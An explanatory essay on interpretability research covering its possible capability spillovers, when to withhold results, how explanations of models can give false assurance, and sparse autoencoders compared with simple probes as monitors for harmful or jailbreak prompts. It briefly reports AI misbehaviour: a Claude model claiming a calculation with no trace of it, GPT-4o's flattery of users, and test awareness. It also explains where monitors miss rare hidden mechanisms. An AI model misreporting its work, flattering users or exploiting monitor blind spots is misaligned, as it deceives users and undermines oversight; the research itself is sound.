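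The two tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* have different origins, and one of them, associative recall, comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others that predates the transformer. Selective copying is also a variation on an older copying task. Mamba's token-dependent updates have another precedent in the gates of recurrent neural networks, which also control what a network keeps and forgets. Gu and Dao chose part of their formula because of that connection.

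The induction-head test also requires no access to a model's internals, since it only compares inputs with outputs. Interpretability gave a reason to think that this test, out of many possible ones, measured something important about language. That reason has looked weaker since Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The architects may have got a useful hint from an overstated claim.

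Many researchers were also looking for an alternative to attention, so somebody would probably have noticed before long that state space models were bad at recall. Gu and Dao refer to an enormous body of research on more efficient versions of attention.

On the other hand, the recall test had existed since 2016, and state space models were still failing it in 2022. Researchers can overlook an idea for years even if it seems obvious afterwards, and Fu and colleagues did use this one. Poli and colleagues openly credit interpretability, and they had little to gain by exaggerating its influence. A reasonable reading is that interpretability brought the designs forward by some months, perhaps a year, and that they would have come without it.

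The three papers also shouldn't count as three separate cases. Tri Dao co-wrote all three, and Daniel Fu and Christopher Ré worked on both H3 and Hyena. A small group of colleagues found induction heads useful and kept using them, which is weaker evidence of a general effect than similar work from three unconnected laboratories.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, treated H3 as the first real example of a previously theoretical worry, but called it unlikely that such architectures would become state of the art. In a reply, a commenter who was apparently the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept working as models grew. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that structure built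 in by hand usually loses to general methods with more computing power. When another commenter asked for exceptions besides attention, he named residual connections, better ways of recording a token's position, and layer normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range.

Mamba and the hybrids weaken this reply somewhat, because designs in the H3 line have now lasted for several years and reached products. But Granite and Nemotron-H weren't the strongest models of their time, so the statement about the state of the art may still be true. Outsiders can't check it, because the leading companies say little about how they build their models.

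Chan thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. He didn't treat the poor record as proof of safety, because so few architectural ideas last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

### The claim of no side effects

In a 2023 thread under *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, one commenter argued that good interpretability tools are also debugging tools, and that engineers in other fields make much faster progress once they can see what their systems are doing. Another asked for a single substantial advance at the state of the art that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and said that until somebody produced one, the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities".

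One reply cited Hyena, which at 335 million parameters was a promising architecture. It didn't meet the challenge as stated because it wasn't a substantial advance at the state of the art. But it does show that "zero" was too strong if the word covers influence on research as well as on finished products.

The same commenter complained that safety researchers relied on private judgement about side effects, and proposed measuring them. A researcher would record a model's general abilities and its performance on a safety task before and after applying a method, then see which had improved. This is a good test for a method that changes a model, such as a new way of detecting hidden malicious behaviour. It would have missed the effect of the research on induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues were studying models rather than improving them, so no score would have changed. The effect came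 later, when other people read the work and designed something new. Measuring this kind of influence means following ideas through citations and interviews, which is slower and much less exact.

The lack of capability gains from interpretability research so far may also reflect how little the field has achieved. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that doubts about the field's usefulness for safety should also apply to its usefulness for capabilities. Its record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the field succeeded.

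Economic pressure may also encourage companies to use interpretability research to make models more capable. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a post titled *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. A commenter observed that most progress besides scale had come from trial and error. As models grow, each trial costs more. Companies may then look for cheaper sources of ideas, and knowledge of how current models work is an obvious one.

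### When should researchers keep results private?

Soares supported interpretability research and doubted that the field was close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that a field good enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem, and he wanted researchers to stop publishing before they reached those improvements. They could still share results freely within a network of people from different organisations who had all promised not to use them to build more powerful AI. He recognised that secrecy would slow the research, and he thought it far more urgent to stop people publishing work meant only to advance capabilities.

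It is hard to know when to stop publishing interpretability findings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* appeared in 2022, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* used a simple memory test based on its finding later that year. Few people would have predicted that the test was the dangerous part, so a rule of going private once results look powerful wouldn't have kept it from being published.

Chan recalled that worry on Twitter about H3 had led him and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, to discuss whether people should publish interpretability work at all. A team could instead publish harmless work as usual and save its caution for the rare findings that might carry most of the risk, showing a worrying result to a few trusted colleagues first. This would restrict the field less than ending publication, though somebody would still have to judge the danger in advance.

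One commenter on Soares's post thought he had underestimated the downside of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a search for one great insight, while the commenter saw it as a technology too. Early cars and software libraries were poor, and they improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small repairs. Interpretability tools would need the same treatment, and secret tools wouldn't get it. Openness also helps people find mistakes. For example, Yin and Steinhardt could test the importance of induction heads because Olsson and colleagues had published their claim.

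Others wanted to change what researchers study. In the discussion of H3, one commenter argued that the field as a whole was probably doing harm. The commenter reasoned that most of the benefit would probably go to capabilities work, because anyone can use a finding, far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities are easier to improve. The commenter preferred research on questions specific to alignment, above all a model's values and how to influence them, and expected broad studies of how transformers work to turn up mostly easy improvements in capability.

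Another participant gave a strong reply to the claim that the easier task must gain more. One more way to improve capabilities may make little difference if many already exist, while a single workable way to align a model could be extremely valuable if there are hardly any. This doesn't settle which effect is larger. The same participant also argued for broad research because it can reveal problems nobody knew to look for, which a narrow study of values is less likely to do.

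The case for targeting is stronger when two projects offer similar safety benefits. A researcher choosing between studying how transformers learn quickly in general and studying when they mislead users should probably choose the second, because it is less useful to someone designing a faster model. But that preference doesn't justify stopping other interpretability research.

### An illustrative estimate

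One way to compare these arguments is to multiply three numbers for each finding: the chance that engineers use it to improve leading models, how many months it would then advance AI, and the share of that gain they would not have got elsewhere.

If engineers have a 10% chance of using a finding that would bring progress forward by three months, but would have found 80% of the gain without it, the expected acceleration is 0.10 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.06 months, or a little under two days. A researcher with good reason to expect a real safety benefit could easily accept that.

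A deeper finding might have only a 1% chance of being used, but bring progress forward by two years if it were. Because such a finding is unusual, we assume that engineers would have found only half the gain without it. The expected acceleration is then 0.01 × 24 × 0.50 = 0.12 months, or nearly four days. This finding is a tenth as likely to be used as the first, but its expected acceleration is twice as large. Someone who looked back over 50 independent findings of this kind would have about a 60% chance of seeing no effect at all, and might wrongly conclude that such research was harmless.

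The total acceleration also depends on the number of findings. If the field produced 50 findings of the first kind in a year and their effects added up, the expected acceleration would be three months. The true total would probably be lower, because many findings would lead engineers to the same improvement.

H3 is evidence mainly about the last of the three numbers. The Gated State Spaces hybrid came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, which suggests that engineers could have got most of the gain in that setting another way. Among models without attention, H3's advantage was much larger, and a much larger share of the gain depended on the new design. Nobody has comparable evidence for the months gained, because that would require knowing how the strongest models would have developed without the finding.

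Even a good estimate of how many months sooner AI will arrive because of interpretability research wouldn't show whether the research was good overall, because its benefits might outweigh the speedup. The commenter who compared interpretability tools to cars would accept AI arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everybody who built a model could look inside it fairly easily and did. That would be worthwhile if the tools reliably showed people what they needed to see.

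## Can an explanation of a model give false assurance?

An interpretability tool's explanation of a model may be wrong, or it may be right about part of the model and leave out the part that matters. Either can produce false assurance, which is confidence in a model's safety that the evidence doesn't justify. Researchers have found examples of both, and the wrong explanations often looked as convincing as the right ones.

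### Explanations that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Saliency maps fall outside the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability because they relate outputs to inputs without tracing the computation in between, but their best-known test applies to any kind of explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased.

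They did this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, which left no real connection between image and label for a map to reveal, and trained a network on them. The network memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

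Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which applies a similar calculation to a late layer. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any network or training data. An edge detector could therefore outline a bird and produce what looks like a sensible account of how the network recognised it.

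Some other methods gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the maps these methods produced, and only a numerical comparison showed that the values for which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original. By then, researchers had already used Guided BackProp in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

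*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided BackProp passed on artificial tasks in which a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be useful elsewhere. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary photograph would look like.

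### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, places in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested a great many places without correcting for coincidences, the mistake they wanted to expose.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports something similar for probes. Its experimenters took BERT, an older language model, and trained probes on its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. The experimenters then repeated this with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random and calculated

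p = (1 + number of random networks that scored at least as well) / 101

The trained model had to beat at least 96 of the 100 random ones to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not do so at any layer.

A network with random weights can pass on useful information because the input already contains it. Words such as "awful" indicate a review's sentiment, and random layers probably scramble them without removing all of that information. The probes could detect sentiment in BERT, but this was not good evidence that BERT had learned to infer it.

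Other findings survived the comparison with random networks. In probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The model's initial vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. The comparison can therefore separate what a model has learned from what was already in the input. It also takes little compute, since several versions need no retraining. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar, and an explanation can pass the test and still be wrong.

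### Two explanations that both fit

Suppose a network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit responsible and applies the usual test of faithfulness. A and B both pass, because each gives the right output when the other is disabled. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

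This example, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, matters for safety if developers want to remove the behaviour. A developer who believes that A is the whole mechanism might disable it and expect the behaviour to stop, but it would continue through B. A researcher can detect this kind of mistake with a different experiment, forcing A to be 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which someone who thought B was the whole circuit would not have predicted. Only the circuit containing both parts gives the right prediction every time. It is obvious which experiments to try in such a small network, but finding them in a large one is an unsolved problem.

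Large models have parallel routes of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues found several on almost every prompt they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one route went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Interventions can also mislead. In one common experiment on language models, a researcher copies part of the activations from one input into the model's run on another. If the output changes as predicted, that part seems to carry the information in question. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues that showed the copied activations can produce the predicted change by switching on a different pathway. The experiment then appears to confirm a false explanation.

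### How much of an induction head has anyone explained?

An incomplete explanation is harder to catch than a wrong one, because everything in it may be true. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research tried to measure what the usual account of induction heads left out. Their method, causal scrubbing, starts with a hypothesis about which information each part of a model uses. The researchers then replace all the other information with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

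They tested a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. They measured its loss, a score that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. On tokens where induction tends to help, the loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they fed the two induction heads an unrelated text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this damage it avoided:

share restored = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

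The first hypothesis, which was close to Elhage and colleagues' account, was that the induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head, and its queries and values come only from the tokens themselves. When the researchers tested each claim separately, the claim about keys restored 79% of the loss, the claim about queries 51%, and the claim about values 90%. The three claims together restored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. They then let the induction heads use more information.

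| What the hypothesis let the induction heads use | Share restored |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four or so first-layer heads | 91% |
| The last three tokens, with some first-layer heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
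| Also exceptions for certain quotation marks, full stops and short words | 89% |

Segerie used the figure of 86% to argue that reverse-engineering was hard even in toy models. That figure is correct for the fourth refinement, and the 89% comes from a fifth. The highest score, 91%, came from a vaguer hypothesis, which left several heads running normally with no account of what they did. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters would score 100% and explain nothing, so the score is only useful alongside a judgement of how specific the hypothesis is.

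The Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess how much the simple three-step account would restore, and their guesses were roughly right. But someone who had read only that account would have had no reason to expect the actual figure of 35%.

Even the 89% figure is a share of what two heads contribute, not of the whole model. It also applies to tokens chosen because induction helps there, and the share is lower across all tokens. Most importantly for safety, loss is an average. Suppose a model has a harmful mechanism that operates on one input in 100,000, and that leaving it out of the explanation adds 5 to the loss on that input. The average loss would rise by 0.00005, about 0.1% of the gap that the Redwood researchers were trying to explain. An explanation that omitted the mechanism could therefore still restore 99.9% of the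 loss, or all of it if the test texts never triggered the mechanism.

This limitation is serious because many of the failures that worry alignment researchers are rare. A model might behave well in every ordinary situation but badly in an unusual one. A high average score is good evidence about ordinary behaviour, which developers can usually study more easily by running the model.

### What attribution graphs leave out

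Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic met the same problem in a much larger model. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other as a model responds to one prompt, and reported getting satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples came from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

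Part of the gap comes from the method. The researchers drew the graphs from a replacement model with 30 million features, which imitates the original imperfectly. They also took the original model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can't show why a head attended to one word instead of another, which is most of what needs explaining about an induction head.

Such gaps make it risky to conclude that a model isn't doing something. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done the calculation, but they found no sign of one in the graph. They said they couldn't rule out computations that their method had missed. A safety auditor who searches a model for a harmful plan and finds nothing can't rule one out either, and the stakes are much higher.

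Segerie also pointed out that even with a complete and correct list of a model's features, people would still have to work out what the whole model would do. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to use one or to a model that recognises weapons in photographs, and harmless parts can combine into something dangerous.

### Casper's complaint about standards

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability researchers had developed habits that made their results look better than they were. He thought they too often chose examples that suited their methods. He still valued the research and found some of it, including the work on curve detectors and modular addition, very convincing.

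One of Casper's targets was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had explained this as a procedure in which the model lists the names, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the procedure gives "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answered "Charlie". The explanation may well have been right for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but it didn't cover everything the model could do.

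Casper also thought people in the field were impressed that a mechanistic method worked at all, when they should have asked whether it worked better than something simpler. For example, researchers had used computer-generated images to show what a neuron responds to. But Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted neurons' responses better from ordinary pictures that strongly activated the neuron than from the generated images. A commenter replied that the generated images can show which aspect of a picture the neuron responds to. Casper agreed that they were a useful addition, but still wanted researchers to test such methods on tasks.

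He wanted tests with known answers. On AXRP, he discussed a benchmark in which researchers plant trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and then see whether interpretability tools can find them. Because the researchers know what they planted, a plausible but wrong explanation fails the test. The weakness is that a planted trojan may be easier to find than a fault that arises on its own during training.

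Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method had worked about a quarter of the time, which partly answers Casper's criticism. They still showed their best cases, but they called them a biased sample. The papers Casper criticised usually gave no such figure, so readers could easily have taken the best results for typical ones.

### From a bad explanation to a bad decision

A false explanation of a model does harm only if somebody believes it and that belief changes a decision. For example, a company might release a model it would otherwise have held back, or cut a test that would have found a fault.

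Suppose that behavioural testing catches 60 of 100 dangerous models, so 40 get through. A company adds an interpretability check that catches 30% of those, which leaves 28. The check helps even though it misses most of the 40. Now suppose that the check makes the company so confident that it cuts its behavioural testing, which then catches only 30 of the 100. The check catches 21 of the remaining 70, so 49 get through, 9 more than before the company added the check.

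Besides this false sense of control, Segerie worried about safety-washing, in which a company uses its safety research to appear more careful than it is. This can happen even when the explanation is correct. A company could publish excellent work on how its model writes poetry, with every limitation described accurately. Politicians who can't judge the work could still be misled into thinking that the company understands its models well enough to control them.

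The argument shows how harm could happen, but not how often it does. Showing that interpretability research had caused harm would require finding a decision that would have gone differently without it, and companies rarely publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to tell. Politicians may also trust a company too much for other reasons, such as its reputation or its lobbying. Safety-washing is a problem for other kinds of safety research too, since a company can advertise its behavioural tests just as easily. Interpretability may be more prone to it because people can easily read too much into a picture of a model's "thoughts".

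### Can better testing and labelling prevent it?

One reply is that interpretability researchers found many of these errors themselves. Redwood Research measured the gaps in the account of induction heads, and Casper later co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a good sign for the published science, but it is less reassuring about an explanation that a company produces privately, shortly before a release, for a model that outsiders can't examine.

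Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the explanation predicted a specific result that might not have occurred. But Lindsey and colleagues noted that some of their checks on internal features were bound to agree with the graph because of how they made the changes, so they gave most weight to the effects on the model's output. A successful intervention also shows that a mechanism exists without ruling out others.

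A partial explanation can still be useful to people who know it is partial. Robert Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if they use other techniques to fill the gaps. How much a partial explanation helps depends on which concepts are missing. A tool that misses a dangerous concept one time in ten will probably catch it eventually, but if the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't detect at all, the tool will miss it however often the model uses it.

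Christopher Potts (2025) works on interpretability and is optimistic about it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would use interpretability to strengthen that testing, and invest in it for when behavioural tests start to fail. He also admitted that he couldn't yet point to a safety success for interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in diagnosing or fixing the problem.

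Under this arrangement, a wrong explanation does limited damage because nobody cancels a test because of it. But the warnings must reach whoever makes the decision. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, states near the beginning that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation. On the cosine example, however, it reports "no evidence at all" of a calculation and omits the researchers' caveat that they might have missed one. Nothing important depended on that cosine, but if a company's safety team found no evidence of a dangerous plan and the same caveat was lost before the finding reached executives, they could release the model believing that somebody had ruled the plan out.

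## Did sparse autoencoders deliver what was hoped of them?

By 2024, much of the field was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped that SAEs would undo superposition and give them a readable list of everything a model represents. SAEs found meaningful features in commercial models, but in 2025 they performed worse than much simpler methods on several practical tasks.

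### Three features in two dimensions

Through superposition, a layer with two neurons can represent three features. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. A feature with strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, to each of the others.

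| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the false readings for B and C are negative, so a cut-off at zero removes them. Many networks already contain such a cut-off, called a ReLU. When A and B are active together, each halves the other's reading, so both seem weaker than they are. When all three are active, they cancel out and all three readings are zero.

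The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active on half of all inputs, B or C will be active 75% of the time that A is. If each is active on 1% of inputs, that falls to about 2%.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements during training. They trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

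A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might noisily simulate much larger ones that have a neuron for every feature, but said it was very unclear how far their results would generalise.

One solution would be to train models that don't use superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this at Anthropic by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explained why with a small calculation. Suppose a model with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly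 there but has to guess among three tokens in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on in the first two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to separate the features after training.

### How an SAE separates them

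For an activation vector x, the SAEs that Anthropic used in 2024 calculate:

strength of feature i = max(0, encoder weights of i · x + bias of i)

rebuilt x = fixed vector + sum over all i of (strength of i × direction of i)

The first line is the encoder, which gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. Its bias works as a threshold, and the cut-off at zero switches off any feature whose reading falls below it, which can remove the kind of interference in the table. The second line is the decoder. It starts from a fixed vector and adds the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. During training, a program adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce:

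loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × sum over all i of (strength of i × length of direction i)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, which is small if the features together account for the activations. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. Researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight. They don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out what each one means afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active.

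The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary can reconstruct the same vector in several ways. In the example with three features, A at strength 1 gives the same point as A at strength 2 plus B and C at strength 1, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both reconstruct the point exactly, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the right answer. The formula includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

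The penalty can also favour a wrong answer. If A and B often occur together, the SAE might learn an extra feature that points halfway between them. It could then rebuild the pair with a total strength of 1 instead of 2, and researchers would see one feature where the network has two. This problem is called feature composition. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team count it among the known faults of SAEs, though they thought a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on it.

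### The hope of a complete list

If an SAE recovered all of a model's features, a safety team could search them for any related to deception, weapons or seizing power. Researchers call this enumerative safety. It is attractive because it might reveal a danger nobody had thought to test for.

Segerie thought the plan would fail even with a perfect list of features, because the danger lies in their combinations. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably involves features for the date, its location and what its users need. None of these is suspicious alone, and removing them would make the model less useful. He also pointed out that researchers had already built tools to label the neurons of image networks automatically, but that these hadn't changed how anyone made those networks safer.

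In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found features in a Claude model for lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading too much into them. A model can have a feature for lying without being inclined to lie, and a model that lacked one might be bad at recognising when someone else was lying.

Segerie's objection is stronger against reading through a list of features once than against monitoring which features are active at a given moment. A feature for deception is unremarkable in a model trained on novels and news reports, but it would be more worrying if it became active while the model was describing its own work. Someone would still have to find out whether the feature was responding to the model's intentions or merely to the subject of deception. Both methods also depend on the SAE having found the relevant features.

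### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The first results were encouraging. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward block had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

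One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features, where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant that he couldn't even guess what a typical neuron represented. The sample was small and the only rater belonged to the team, but the gap was very large. When a Claude model wrote explanations and used them to predict new activations, features again did better than neurons.

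Some features were also very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Training the decoder doesn't involve the model's output, so this was good evidence that the feature was part of the model's computation.

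Bricken and colleagues also compared their model with a random network, the same kind of control as in the BERT experiment with film reviews. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others. This suggests the trained model's features reflected something it had learned as well as patterns in the text. But they judged the scrambled model's features by inspection and gave no score for the comparison.

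Even in this small model, it was unclear how many features a complete list should contain. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of true features, and that smaller SAEs gave a useful summary of that set.

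Anthropic was optimistic about interpreting larger models, writing in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

Researchers succeeded in scaling SAEs to commercial models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported on SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In June, OpenAI described a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4.

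The best-known feature in Claude responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in code is more informative. It responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and turning it down made Claude give the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. A feature that was just a convenient label for certain texts would be unlikely to have such precise effects in both directions.

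### What was missing from the dictionary

The same study gave reasons to doubt that a complete list was achievable. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features (ones that ever activate). About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead, which left 12 million live ones. To find a feature for such a concept, it would have needed more than 80 times as many live features and more training data.

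This is a particular problem for safety, because knowledge of how to make an unusual weapon is presumably much rarer in ordinary text than the names of London boroughs. An SAE can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of other features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together be enough to identify New York City. But someone reading the list of features would have to notice the combination, so Segerie's objection applies here too.

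A feature can also be in the dictionary but fail to activate when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues mostly measured specificity, or how often the concept was present when the feature was active. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, or how often the feature was active when the concept was present. A safety alarm needs both, because a feature that is active only when the concept is present may still miss most cases.

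### SAEs against simple probes

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do something useful that researchers couldn't already do easily. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safeguards. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as one that asked the model to copy a dangerous request in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, so it might rely on accidental differences between the training examples. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to avoid this and do better on the new prompts.

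Instead, the ordinary probe generalised better. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A score of 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts well. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

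The team then ran a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This tests whether the SAE preserves the relevant information, however many features it is spread across. The table shows how much the probe's score fell.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

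For the original SAE, the drop was about 27 times as large on new kinds of prompt as on familiar ones. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered much more for new ones, and a safety monitor will receive prompts that its designers didn't expect.

The implications for SAEs in general are less clear. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE might not capture it in a few features. They admitted that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should have beaten the linear probe. But a company choosing a monitor would have little reason to pick the SAE, since the linear probe was cheaper and more accurate.

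One task could have been a bad choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and others, covers a wide variety of datasets and focuses on conditions in which SAEs seemed likely to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. In every condition, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, so the researchers also compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with one that added SAE probes, which would show a benefit even if SAEs were only occasionally the best choice. They could not find a way of adding SAEs that consistently improved the results.

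In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results, and that the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they worked hard on a simpler method. For instance, SAEs seemed better at picking up information spread over many tokens, because researchers could take each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. But SAEs had no consistent advantage over a probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

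Other teams had similar results outside probing. Smith and colleagues cite negative results from Wu and colleagues on steering and from Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Anthropic later tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, no method, including SAEs, beat a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

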